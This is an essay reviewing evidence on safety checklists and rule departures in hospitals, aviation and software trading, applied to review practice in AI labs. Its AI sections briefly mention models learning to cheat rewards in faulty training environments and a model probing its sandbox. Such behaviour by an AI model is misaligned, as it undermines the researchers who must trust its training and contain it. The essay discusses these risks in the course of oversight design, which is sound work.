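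The unit's leaders then told the doctors about the checklist and gave nurses the authority to stop a procedure if they saw a violation, except in an emergency. One person involved told Relias Media, in *'Zero' heroes are those that speak up for safety*, that nurses could now tell a doctor, "No, you need to stop." If the doctor did not correct the violation, the nurse was to page the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. In the first month, nurses had to intervene in 12 of 38 procedures.

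At first, nurses said it was not their job to police doctors, and residents (doctors in specialist training) expected to lose credibility and authority if nurses corrected them. The unit's leaders met both groups and presented the checklist as a matter of patient safety and teamwork. Nurses later reported that the checklist made it easier to speak up, because everyone expected them to. It took less than three minutes to complete.

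The infection rate in this unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in early 1998 to zero in late 2002, and the unit had two infections over the next 16 months. In a cardiac surgery ICU at the same hospital, which received the teaching but none of the other measures, the rate fell from 5.7 to 1.6. That unit's trend was not statistically significant, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the surgical unit might have improved somewhat without the other measures. The nurses also got their authority last, nearly three years after the new policy on lines and more than two years after the supply cart. Berenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the five measures.

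The study is mainly about trainees, because residents inserted most of the lines in the ICU. Residents rotated through the unit, and Berenholtz and colleagues thought this turnover probably explained why nurses kept finding violations in 15% to 25% of insertions. The most experienced doctor involved was the attending physician, whose role was to back up the nurse, and nobody tested what happened when a nurse had to stop the attending.

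### When infections fall anyway

English hospitals tried to repeat Michigan's success between 2009 and 2011. In *'Matching Michigan'*, Bion, Richardson and colleagues report on 215 of the country's 223 ICUs, which joined the programme in four non-randomised groups at different times. In adult units the average infection rate fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 across all the groups, close to the level Michigan had reached.

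The infection rate fell no faster after staff received the training than it had before, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care declined in parallel, and a programme for ICU staff could hardly have prevented those. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a general decline in hospital infections. Units also differed widely in how often they took blood samples to look for infection, so the measurements were uneven.

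The English units had less room to improve than Michigan's because their average infection rate was about half as high at the start. Bion told *Infection Control Today* that they had been performing well from the beginning. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study of how 17 English units responded, classed the programme's impact as low in 11 of them.

Michigan's improvement may still have been real despite the English result. *Explaining Matching Michigan* cites later research with better controls, including a trial that randomised hospitals outside Michigan to the programme. Hospitals that used it improved by more than the general trend. Researchers in Israel counted both bloodstream infections linked to central lines and those that were not. In *Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection*, line infections fell from 7.4 per 1,000 line-days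 in 2012 to about 2.0 in 2019, a drop of 73%. Over the same period, the rate of other bloodstream infections, calculated from the yearly counts, fell from 5.4 to 3.1 per 1,000 patient-days, a drop of about 43%. If the other infections reflect the general trend, a good part of the improvement in line infections would have happened anyway, but some of it was specific to lines.

Conclusions can depend on the method of analysis. *Impact of a Multimodal Infection Control Intervention on Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections*, published in 2026, compared average infection rates in an ICU before and after a package of measures and found no significant fall. An interrupted time-series analysis, which looks at how the trend changes once a measure starts, found that infections began to decline after the package was introduced. The numbers were small (17 cases before the change and 25 after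 it in the analysis of which microbes were responsible), so neither result is very secure.

### The dispute over the surgical checklist

The surgical checklist is more widely used than the one for central lines, but its results have been harder to interpret. The World Health Organization (WHO) version has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items confirm facts, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Others require the team to discuss what might go wrong.

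In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported on the introduction of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions notes in *What's New in the Patient Safety World* that this happened even though teams did not complete every item. The study compared patients before and after the change and had no separate control group. Even so, the WHO estimated that worldwide use of the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

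A larger study covered Ontario, which in July 2010 began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, and the complication rate was nearly unchanged, at 3.86% before and 3.82% after.

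Some individual results improved while others worsened. Fewer patients had to return unexpectedly to the operating room, but the recorded rate of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, rose from 0.03% to 0.07%. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. With so many comparisons, a few differences would probably appear even if the checklist did nothing. The study's main weakness is that it took complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than a review of patients' charts, although deaths are much harder to miscount.

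Urbach and colleagues pointed out that no randomised trial had yet shown a surgical checklist to be effective. A year later, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reported a trial that did, covering roughly 4,500 operations in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. In this stepped-wedge design, every specialty eventually adopted the checklist, but in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison for those that had started. Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

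The random order makes general improvement over time a less likely explanation for the results than in the 2009 study. But five groups are very few to randomise, and the staff knew when they were using the checklist. The trial is good evidence that the checklist can reduce complications, and weaker evidence about its effect on deaths.

Scotland's results look more like the 2009 result than like Ontario's. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, describes a study of Scottish hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less convincing explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other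 parts of that programme may have contributed to the fall.

### Why Ontario found so little

Supporters of the checklist mostly blamed poor use. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study, doubted those figures, and The Hospitalist covered his doubts in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At each hospital, a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically recorded whether a team had completed the list. Such a record can look the same whether the surgeon stopped and listened or a nurse ticked the boxes while everyone else carried on.

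Urbach and colleagues took this possibility seriously, citing a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Patients whose teams completed it had much lower odds of dying than patients treated before the hospital introduced it (an odds ratio of 0.23, where 1 would mean no difference). Patients whose teams completed only part of it had no better odds than before. Much of the apparent benefit of full completion may come from which patients got the full checklist. A team operating on someone who is bleeding to death has less time for a form, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

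Training may also explain part of the difference. Most of the other studies with large benefits combined a checklist with extensive team training, or used much longer lists that followed the patient from admission to discharge. Ontario did not require formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals used some special programme or teaching to introduce the list. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues concluded in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists* that surgical teams have to change how they behave, and built a twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina around this idea.

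Alternatively, the early studies may have exaggerated the benefit. People often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). Surgery also tends to get safer over time, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. Urbach's study also had a before-and-after design, but a general improvement over time would have made the checklist look more effective than it was. The design is therefore unlikely to explain Ontario's result.

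A small benefit is also possible. The fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% is about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations, which would be well worth a few minutes of each team's time if the checklist caused it. Ontario's result is statistically compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase. It rules out a halving of deaths like the one reported in 2009, at least for a checklist introduced the way Ontario did it.

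Some Canadian critics went further and objected to the study's publication. In a reply that Longwoods published, they called its methods and conclusions troubling and worried that the study would harm patients. One of them had travelled across Canada to help hospitals introduce the checklist, so he knew how it worked in practice but also had a stake in its success.

Hospitals may have used the checklist poorly, and the early results may also have been exaggerated. The Norwegian trial is good evidence that the checklist has some effect, but the Ontario results make it doubtful that mandating it will reliably save many lives, even when reported compliance is nearly perfect. A laboratory should therefore be careful with completion figures. If it asks researchers to tick a box marked "grader checked", the completion rate will soon be close to 100%, but the laboratory will know little about how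 many of them opened the grader's inputs.

### Do checklists help experts in particular?

The large hospital studies did not compare senior with junior staff. Fully trained surgeons and anaesthetists took part, so the results have some bearing on experts, but an average improvement could come mostly from less experienced members of the team. Smaller experiments address the question more directly.

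In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested 17 operating-room teams of working clinicians from three institutions in 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. Each team handled half of its emergencies with checklists and half from memory, randomly assigned. The teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps recommended in guidelines when working from memory and 6% when using checklists. Every team did better with the checklists.

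Even a veteran may go years between these emergencies, which is probably why memory failed so often. The comparison is fair because the same people worked under both conditions. But the patient was a mannequin, the participants knew researchers were assessing them, and the study measured missed steps, not deaths. The teams also included people with different amounts of experience, so we can't tell whether the most senior members benefited as much as the others.

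The crisis lists are compatible with the rule at Johns Hopkins that nurses should not stop a procedure in an emergency. Halting an urgent line insertion delays the patient's treatment, whereas reading a list aloud during a cardiac arrest helps the team to act. An emergency may be a good reason to suspend someone's power to stop the work, but people under that much pressure still need reminders.

Matthew Sibbald and colleagues tested experts more directly. They were concerned that a checklist might hinder experts, as written explanations had hindered Sweller's more experienced apprentices. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (2013), they asked 15 experts to interpret 18 electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). The experts corrected more of their mistakes when they rechecked a diagnosis with a checklist than without one, and the checklist did not noticeably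 increase their mental load.

The checklist probably worked better because of its timing. The experts could read the ECG in their own way and use the list only afterwards, as with a do-confirm checklist, so it did not interrupt their reading. But fifteen people is a small sample, and reading an ECG for an experiment is easier to interrupt than treating a patient.

A later study by Sibbald's group, *Finding and fixing mistakes* (2014), compared levels of experience. Forty-four clinicians, from novices to experts, each interpreted ten ECGs and then checked their answers against a list. Clinicians at every level found and fixed mistakes, but novices benefited most, as one would expect if experts make fewer errors. The result supports asking experts to use a short list, although the laboratory will gain less from each minute an expert spends checking than from each minute a newcomer does. Whether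 it is worth having experts use the list depends on how serious the remaining errors could be.

None of these experiments supports the claim that experts perform worse when they use a checklist to confirm their work. Benner's criticism of rules concerned a different problem, how to tell which tasks matter. Arriaga's teams still had to recognise which crisis they were in before a checklist could help them.

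### What carries over to AI research

The guidelines for central lines were well suited to a compulsory check because doctors insert lines often, the correct steps hardly vary, and a nearby nurse can see whether the doctor has washed his hands. Some steps in an AI lab are similar. For example, a colleague can tell whether a grader receives the chain of thought by opening a few of its inputs. Doctors at Johns Hopkins knew the guidelines but did not always follow them, and there is little reason to expect a senior researcher's knowledge of graders to protect her much better from forgetting a setting.

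Predicting how a model might exploit a reward is more like deciding whether a patient still needs a line. Berenholtz and colleagues found that this decision involved too many considerations for a detailed guideline, so they added a question to the doctors' daily rounds form asking whether any lines could come out, and left the answer to the doctors' judgement. A laboratory could similarly require every researcher, including senior ones, to write down the two or three most likely ways for a model to cheat in their environment, without telling them how to find them.

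The nurse needed to recognise a missed step, have the authority to stop the doctor, and know that the attending physician would support her. She didn't need to be better than the doctor at inserting lines. With the same authority and support, a junior engineer could check a senior researcher's work on a grader for missed steps. He would be much less able to judge whether her reward was well designed, and if a rule required him to approve it, he might sign off without really evaluating it.

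Staff opinion is a poor guide to whether a check reduces errors. In research summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, a programme of checklists and teaching had significantly reduced line infections, yet a year later ICU nurses did not see it as an example of improved safety. Staff can't notice the infections that a programme prevents. Senior researchers who say that a check has never helped them may be right, but they may also have forgotten the small corrections it led them to make.

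Laboratories will find it harder than hospitals to measure the benefit of checks. A line infection usually appears while the patient is still on the ward, but a model that has learned to cheat from a faulty environment may show no obvious sign of it, and researchers may never trace the problem to the environment. Even with data from 200,000 operations, Urbach and colleagues could not distinguish a small fall in deaths from no fall. A laboratory that trains a few large models a year cannot directly measure whether a check prevents a rare disaster.

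A laboratory can measure missed steps, as Arriaga's team did. For example, it could put known faults into copies of old environments and ask researchers to review half of them with a checklist and half without, in random order. Recording each person's experience would also show whether the checklist helped experienced researchers, which the large hospital studies could not show. Before making the check compulsory, the laboratory could follow the example of the two weeks of quiet observation at Johns Hopkins by examining its last 50 environments for faults the check would have caught. Finding faults in 15 of them would make a strong case for the check. Finding none would weaken the case but not settle it, because a fault that affects as many as 6% of environments could be absent from a sample of that size by chance.

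The hospital studies differ most from the researcher's evening in how long the expert has to wait. At Johns Hopkins, the nurse was normally already in the room and the form took under three minutes. None of these studies tested a check that makes an expert wait until the next morning. They give a laboratory good reason to require a check that takes a few minutes, but whether it is worth a night's delay depends on how serious the fault could be and how easily someone could undo it after the run has started. If the laboratory wants results like those in the ICU, it should first try to have someone available in the evening to do the check.

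## Why do experienced people depart from procedures, and what follows?

The doctors at Johns Hopkins had passed a test on infection control, but nurses still had to stop some of them for missing a step. A manager might call that carelessness, while a doctor might reply that the step made no sense for that patient. Hale and Borys reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found a similar division among researchers.

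On the top-down view, rules are fixed limits that experts set in advance for the people doing the work, and departing from them is bad behaviour to suppress. On the bottom-up view, the real rules are the ones skilled people work out on the job, and much of their competence is the ability to adapt written guidance to circumstances.

*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) restates the strengths and blind spots that Hale and Borys found in each view. Under the top-down view, rules give inspectors something to check and newcomers something to follow until they develop their own judgement. But managers who hold this view tend to assume that every departure deserves blame. They leave the rules alone until the work changes or an accident happens, and they add another rule for each awkward exception.

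The bottom-up view accounts for exceptions and draws on the knowledge of people who do the job. But outsiders can't see which rules are really in force, so newcomers struggle to learn them and nobody examines them for new risks. It is also hard to tell whether someone departed from a rule because she understood the situation or because she distrusts rules in general. When a senior researcher skips a check, for example, the laboratory's log looks the same in either case.

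### What people gain by working around a rule

To find out what departures achieve, Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues interviewed 12 of the 55 members of a Dutch air force squadron about what made their jobs difficult and how they dealt with it. They found 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted, and in 22 of them the staff had developed a regular workaround. For example, one person had combined the many documents that staff had to carry on their iPads into a single file with shortcuts, which saved time and broke no rule.

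Twelve of the 22 workarounds did break a rule or guideline, ranging from a personal learning goal to a flight rule. The researchers rated four of the 22 as slightly increasing risk, four as reducing it, and 19 as improving productivity. So the staff were mostly trying to get the work done, and only sometimes dealing with a danger that the rules had missed. This weakens the argument that an expert who departs from a procedure has probably seen something its author did not.

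The squadron hid seven of the twelve rule-breaking workarounds from the rest of the air force, and the interviewees blamed the organisation's strict attitude to compliance. Only one of the 22 workarounds had been tested for new risks, and none had been added to the written rules. The air force therefore lost some useful ideas, and the chance to stop some bad ones, because of its strictness.

The study is small, and the researchers chose this squadron because they thought it was good at finding workarounds. They also relied on what people told them, and someone whose shortcut had nearly caused an accident might not have mentioned it.

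### Two ways to get it wrong

Sidney Dekker, one of the researchers in the squadron study, had described the underlying dilemma much earlier in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003). He argued that people can cause harm by sticking to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, or by adapting it without knowing enough about what is going on. He called this a double bind because others can blame them for inflexibility in the first case and disobedience in the second.

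Dekker thought that people under pressure to comply want more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and may run out of time to find it. But if an organisation gives people more freedom without training them to use it, more of their adaptations will fail. He recommended finding out why practice differs from the written procedure, and teaching people when and how to adapt. For example, an airline can decide in advance which tasks its pilots should drop first when they have too much to do.

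Some of his evidence comes from aircraft maintenance. Mechanics may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with several faults for its next flight, perhaps without the right parts. A mechanic who signs off the job means that he got it done despite the shortages, but his supervisor takes the signature to mean that he followed the procedures.

Dekker also points to naval aircraft carriers, which had a remarkable safety record although their crews had written down little about how to run flight operations. This is good evidence that safe work doesn't always need a manual, but other people on a carrier could still stop an expert. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, mention research on such organisations in which even the lowest-ranking staff could suspend operations.

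Dekker also objects to how people count violations after accidents. A study for an aircraft manufacturer had named pilots' departures from basic procedure as the primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replied that departures may be just as common on flights that end safely, in which case we learn little from finding that they preceded a crash. To judge a departure, we need to know how often people make it when nothing goes wrong, or to show how it led to the accident.

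### Did a checklist doom Swissair 111?

Dekker's main example of rigid rule-following is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998 with 229 people on board. He relied on a January 1999 Wall Street Journal article, which reported that the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early to reach a suitable landing weight. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on going through the smoke checklists. Dekker concluded that following the rules had become increasingly irrelevant to what was happening in the aircraft.

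The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) had not released its final report when the journal accepted his paper. That report, *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, contains a timeline. About 53 minutes after take-off, the pilots noticed an unusual smell, which they attributed to the air conditioning. Less than four minutes later, they radioed that they had smoke in the cockpit and needed to divert, and they soon turned towards Halifax. Ten minutes after the first smell, they decided to dump fuel, and air traffic control turned them away from the airport to do it. At 13 and a half minutes, the autopilot disconnected and other systems began to fail in quick succession. The aircraft hit the water less than 21 minutes after the first smell.

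The captain had 10,800 flying hours and taught other pilots in the simulator to use the checklist for smoke of unknown origin. But neither pilot had any record of a real emergency in flight. They had practised the procedure without the feedback that would have taught them how quickly a hidden fire can spread.

TSB's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, an executive summary, concludes that the pilots could not have landed safely even if they had begun an emergency descent when they first radioed for help. According to *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, a passage from the inquiry posted online, investigators calculated that the aircraft would have crossed the start of the runway about 12 minutes after the call at the earliest. By then, the autopilot would have been out for two minutes and the flight recorders for half a minute. The list of findings in TSB (2022) goes further and states that a safe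 landing was impossible from any point after the first smell.

So the plane would not have landed safely even if the crew had followed the co-pilot's plan instead of the checklist. The crew were also probably not following rules blindly. The airline had trained them to land overweight in an emergency if necessary, but they judged from the few signs they had that this was not yet an emergency. They were mistaken, because a fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no smoke detectors.

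The TSB did find fault with the procedures. The smoke checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as the crew had before the crash or longer, and it left landing preparations until the end. According to the TSB's *SR 111 Investigation Report*, the airline preferred one-page checklists, so it printed some notes in type smaller than official guidelines recommended.

Swissair had also kept a separate checklist for smoke from the air conditioning after the manufacturer merged its two smoke checklists in its operating manual. The airline did this so that pilots who were completely certain of the source would not have to cut electrical power. That was reasonable, but it gave little protection to crews who were certain but had misidentified the source.

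Investigators wanted a better procedure and did not suggest giving the captain more freedom to ignore the existing one. Regulations had not required a firefighting plan, so nobody had told the crew to search aggressively for the source of the smoke and prepare quickly to land. A checklist that began with landing would not have saved this flight, but it might save one with a slower fire. A laboratory could likewise instruct staff to pause a training run before diagnosing the problem when a model starts probing its sandbox.

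### The check that the Bedford crew stopped doing

On 31 May 2014, the crew of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet at Bedford, Massachusetts, left out a pre-take-off check that they had almost never done in full. They were not adapting to an emergency. A parked G-IV has a gust lock, which holds its control surfaces still so that the wind doesn't damage them. The pilots forgot to release it when they started the engines. The check, which required them to move the controls through their full range, would have shown them that the lock was on. The jet ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing all seven people on board.

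The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the aircraft's data recorder and reported in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* that the pilots had not performed a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. An earlier count from the investigation's files, reported in AIN's *NTSB Docket on Bedford Accident Details Crew Actions* (2015), was two complete checks in 176 flights. AIN described the crew as experienced and certified under an industry safety standard.

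The Bedford crew probably left the control lock on by mistake, but a later NTSB safety alert called the missing check "intentional, habitual noncompliance". Recorder data can't show intent, but two pilots are unlikely to have simply forgotten the same step on nearly every flight. The check exists because pilots sometimes forget the lock, and the alert cited four accidents within two years in which pilots had tried to fly with control locks in place. By skipping the check, the crew gave up their protection against a mistake that experienced pilots can still make.

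The aircraft also had a hard stop, but it failed. A mechanical link between the gust lock and the throttle should have kept the pilots from moving the throttle more than 6 degrees while the lock was on. Investigators tested nine other G-IVs and found that the throttle could move three to four times as far. Gulfstream had not ensured that the device worked as intended, and the Federal Aviation Administration had missed the problem when it certified the aircraft. A laboratory that replaces a manual check with an automatic one should therefore try to load a faulty environment now and then, to make sure the check still blocks it.

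For about 11 seconds after the captain said aloud that the lock was on, the crew could still have stopped the jet on the paved surface. But they took about ten seconds to apply the brakes and another four to reduce power.

### How common the omission was

At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) looked for the same omission elsewhere. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check on 15.62% of the flights and no check on 2.03%. The industry-wide rates may be higher, because only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those operators were probably more careful than most.

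The survey also covered the months before and after the accident, which killed seven people, and found very little change in how crews behaved. The share of flights with no check fell from 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% afterwards, but was back to about 2% by the end of 2015. The share with partial checks hardly changed. Overall, 17.66% of flights lacked a full check before the NTSB published its final report in September 2015, and 17.58% lacked one in the three months after it, even though an explanation of the accident was widely available.

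The survey provides the comparison Dekker asked for. Incomplete checks were common, and the great majority of those flights must have ended safely, so nobody could have predicted the Bedford crash just from knowing that the crew skipped checks. But the case against the crew's habit holds even if skipped checks don't predict crashes, because a full check that night would have revealed the locked controls while the aircraft was still on the ground.

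The Bedford pilots were also unusual. They omitted a full check before nearly every flight, while the crews in the survey omitted it before fewer than one in five. Many crews do the check every time, so it can't be especially hard to fit into the work.

### How skipping becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, called this process the normalisation of deviance. As Dekker explains, a person departs slightly from a rule and nothing bad happens, so the new way of working becomes the standard. The next departure is a small step from the new standard, although it may be a large one from the original rule. People don't feel they are breaking rules, because they are doing what their colleagues do and expect.

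Several things speed this up. Rule-writers often have the worst case in mind, so the rule seems excessive on an ordinary day. The time saved by a shortcut is easier to measure than the loss of safety. An unofficial shortcut can also become a sign of skill. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues note from earlier research that people often learn shortcuts from more experienced coworkers. If a senior researcher skips a check, the junior staff who work with her may skip it too, without knowing as well as she does which environments are risky.

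Scott Snook described a related process, practical drift, in his book on how American fighters accidentally shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 peacekeepers. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, explains Snook's model in four stages. First, an organisation designs its rules assuming that everything one group does will immediately affect the others. In daily work the groups turn out to be fairly independent, but people follow the rules anyway. They then gradually adjust the rules to their own tasks. Finally, a rare event suddenly makes the groups depend on one another, and their local habits no longer fit together.

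Snook adds that each group tends to assume the others still follow the original rules. This makes drift dangerous even when every local shortcut is sensible. One team at a laboratory might stop checking whether its sandbox has internet access because its models can't do much online. Another team might then borrow the sandbox for a much more capable model and assume someone has tested it.

A common response to such a disaster is to tighten the rules. Dekker, drawing on Snook's book, recounts that after the helicopters were shot down, headquarters in Europe sent out rules in documents several inches thick to guarantee that it would never happen again. Snook thought that tighter rules leave more room for drift because they are further from what ordinary work requires. That seems right for long, detailed manuals, but less so for a single check that takes a minute and catches something serious.

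### Why a clean record says so little

Drift persists partly because people learn little about rare faults from experience. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew leaves the gust lock on once in every 1,000 take-offs. The chance of it not doing so in 175 take-offs in a row is about 84% (0.999^175). A crew that always did the check and a crew that never did would then most likely have the same record, so neither would learn from its own flights that the check mattered.

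If a fault occurs with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming the attempts are independent and someone notices every fault.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of none in 60 attempts | In 175 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 17% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 84% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

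Suppose a senior researcher has launched 60 environments without a check and made no serious errors. Her manager thinks she is equally likely to be an ordinary researcher, who makes a serious error in 1 launch in 100, or an exceptional one, who does so in 1 in 1,000. An exceptional researcher would have a clean record 94% of the time and an ordinary one 55% of the time. After seeing the record, the manager should be about 63% confident that she is exceptional, up from 50%. That is a reason to think better of her, but hardly enough to exempt her from the check. She would need about 3,000 clean launches before the manager could rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from her record alone, with the usual 95% confidence.

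A laboratory also has to apply the rate to everyone who works there. If 20 researchers each launch 60 environments and all of them are exceptional by this standard, about 19 can truthfully say that skipping the check has never hurt them. But there is still a 70% chance that at least one of their 1,200 environments had a serious fault. The laboratory would therefore be wrong to rely on their experience, even if all 20 described it honestly.

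A record can also look clean because nobody noticed the faults. A pilot who tries to take off with a locked control notices within seconds, but the fault that let graders see the chain of thought at Anthropic went unnoticed long enough to affect three models.

Sixty clean launches are good evidence that a researcher makes visible errors in fewer than one launch in ten, because someone who erred that often would have only about a 0.2% chance of such a run. Experience can therefore justify dropping a check for common, easily seen faults, but not one for rare or hidden faults, which are usually the ones a laboratory most needs to check for.

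### When the rules themselves are to blame

Sometimes people depart from a procedure because it is a bad one. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, says that people often respond to tragic accidents by writing rules, even for pastimes such as canoeing and hill walking, though it notes that there is little literature on the subject. Rulebooks tend to grow and seldom shrink, because adding a rule is a visible response to an accident, and if a rule is removed, somebody has to answer for the next accident.

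Leemann, who worked in industrial safety for more than 40 years, says that people who write procedures also want to protect themselves. They don't want anyone to trace an accident back to a badly written procedure, so they imagine the worst case and write to prevent it. Such a procedure may protect its author better than it protects the workers. Havinga and colleagues mention a similar problem with policies that give workers authority to stop unsafe work. Companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to use this authority, and after an accident the company can use the signature to hold them responsible for not stopping.

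Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues use the term "safety clutter" for activities that an organisation carries out in the name of safety but that do little to make the work itself safer. Clutter wastes time and probably also weakens useful rules. If a researcher has to confirm 40 items before each run and knows that 35 are pointless, she is likely to click through all of them, including the five useful ones. Laboratories should be willing to delete pointless checks so that senior staff take the remaining ones seriously.

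Havinga and colleagues observed how workers treat a rule they can't follow. One of the researchers spent three months at an Australian water utility and rode along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to another crew better placed to finish it, and considered this normal. They sometimes considered stopping because of a procedure, but rarely did. If they couldn't comply with it at that site, the next crew probably couldn't either, so stopping would delay the repair without making it safer.

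This suggests that the researcher in the evening is more likely to accept a check if she has something else she can do. The laboratory might let her start the new environment on a small, isolated copy of the model while she waits for her colleague. She would lose less time and have less reason to persuade herself that the check was unnecessary.

Why someone broke a rule also affects what managers should do about it. Gill's *Rule Breaking in Organizations* reviews 254 publications on deliberate rule-breaking and sorts the explanations by whether the purpose was constructive or destructive, and whether the impulse came from the individual or the people around them. A researcher might skip a check to get credit for finishing first, to help a colleague meet a deadline, or because her team has taught her that good researchers don't bother with it.

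Managers often assume that people depart from procedures out of selfishness and punish them, but Gill says punishment is often ineffective. Punishing one researcher for a habit that her whole team shares is unlikely to change the team, and the others may learn mainly to hide it, as the Dutch squadron did. A laboratory can still require a procedure after it understands why people depart from it. If the check takes two minutes and guards against a rare but serious fault, the laboratory should keep it and explain to the team why it is worth the time.

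## What does software engineering show about mandatory review and approval?

Software companies change live systems constantly, so they have had to decide when an engineer may make a change without review or approval. Their experience is also the closest to an AI lab's, because a lab's environments, graders and sandboxes are software.

Companies mostly rely on three controls for code changes. In peer review, a colleague reads a proposed change (a pull request) before the author merges it into the shared code. In outside approval, a senior manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board, decides whether the change may go ahead, although they may never have worked on the code. Automated tests run the new code and block its release if it fails. The evidence for each control is quite different, though people often call all three "review".

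### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated system, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight's staff wrote new code for SMARS so that the firm could join a programme the New York Stock Exchange would launch on August 1. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later investigated what happened, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account.

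Knight meant the new code to replace a feature called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had used a counter to track the shares it traded and stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. If anyone switched Power Peg on again, it would keep trading after the customer's order was complete.

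Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages, starting July 27, and a technician forgot to copy it to one of them. No second technician reviewed the installation, and the SMARS group did not require such a review. The group had no written procedures for releasing code, though other groups at Knight did.

On August 1, seven servers worked correctly while the eighth sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings, according to an SEC press release (2013).

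The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the disaster. The SEC had the benefit of hindsight, but its conclusion is convincing because the check would have been easy. A second technician would only have had to compare eight servers, and wouldn't have needed to know more about trading software than the first. The SEC did not report how experienced the first technician was, but the mistake looks like a slip, which experienced technicians also make.

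Knight also missed several warnings. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Nobody had connected that limit to the software that sent the orders, so the trading continued. An automatic stop could have greatly reduced the loss, though it would not have prevented the original mistake.

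Knight required senior approval for its periodic reviews of risk controls, but not for releases. A senior member of each business unit had to approve the review work, and eight senior employees signed statements for the chief executive's annual certificate. Their signatures gave the firm assurance about the system, but the reviews never examined its main weakness, because they didn't consider whether SMARS might malfunction or whether the firm needed controls on releasing code. These people did not approve the August release, so we can't tell whether a senior approver would have noticed the server that had been missed.

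Knight's engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is normally a sensible way to deal with a bad release, but this time it activated Power Peg on those servers too. This was an example of what Dekker calls an adaptation that fails. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose later would have worked even if nobody understood the fault.

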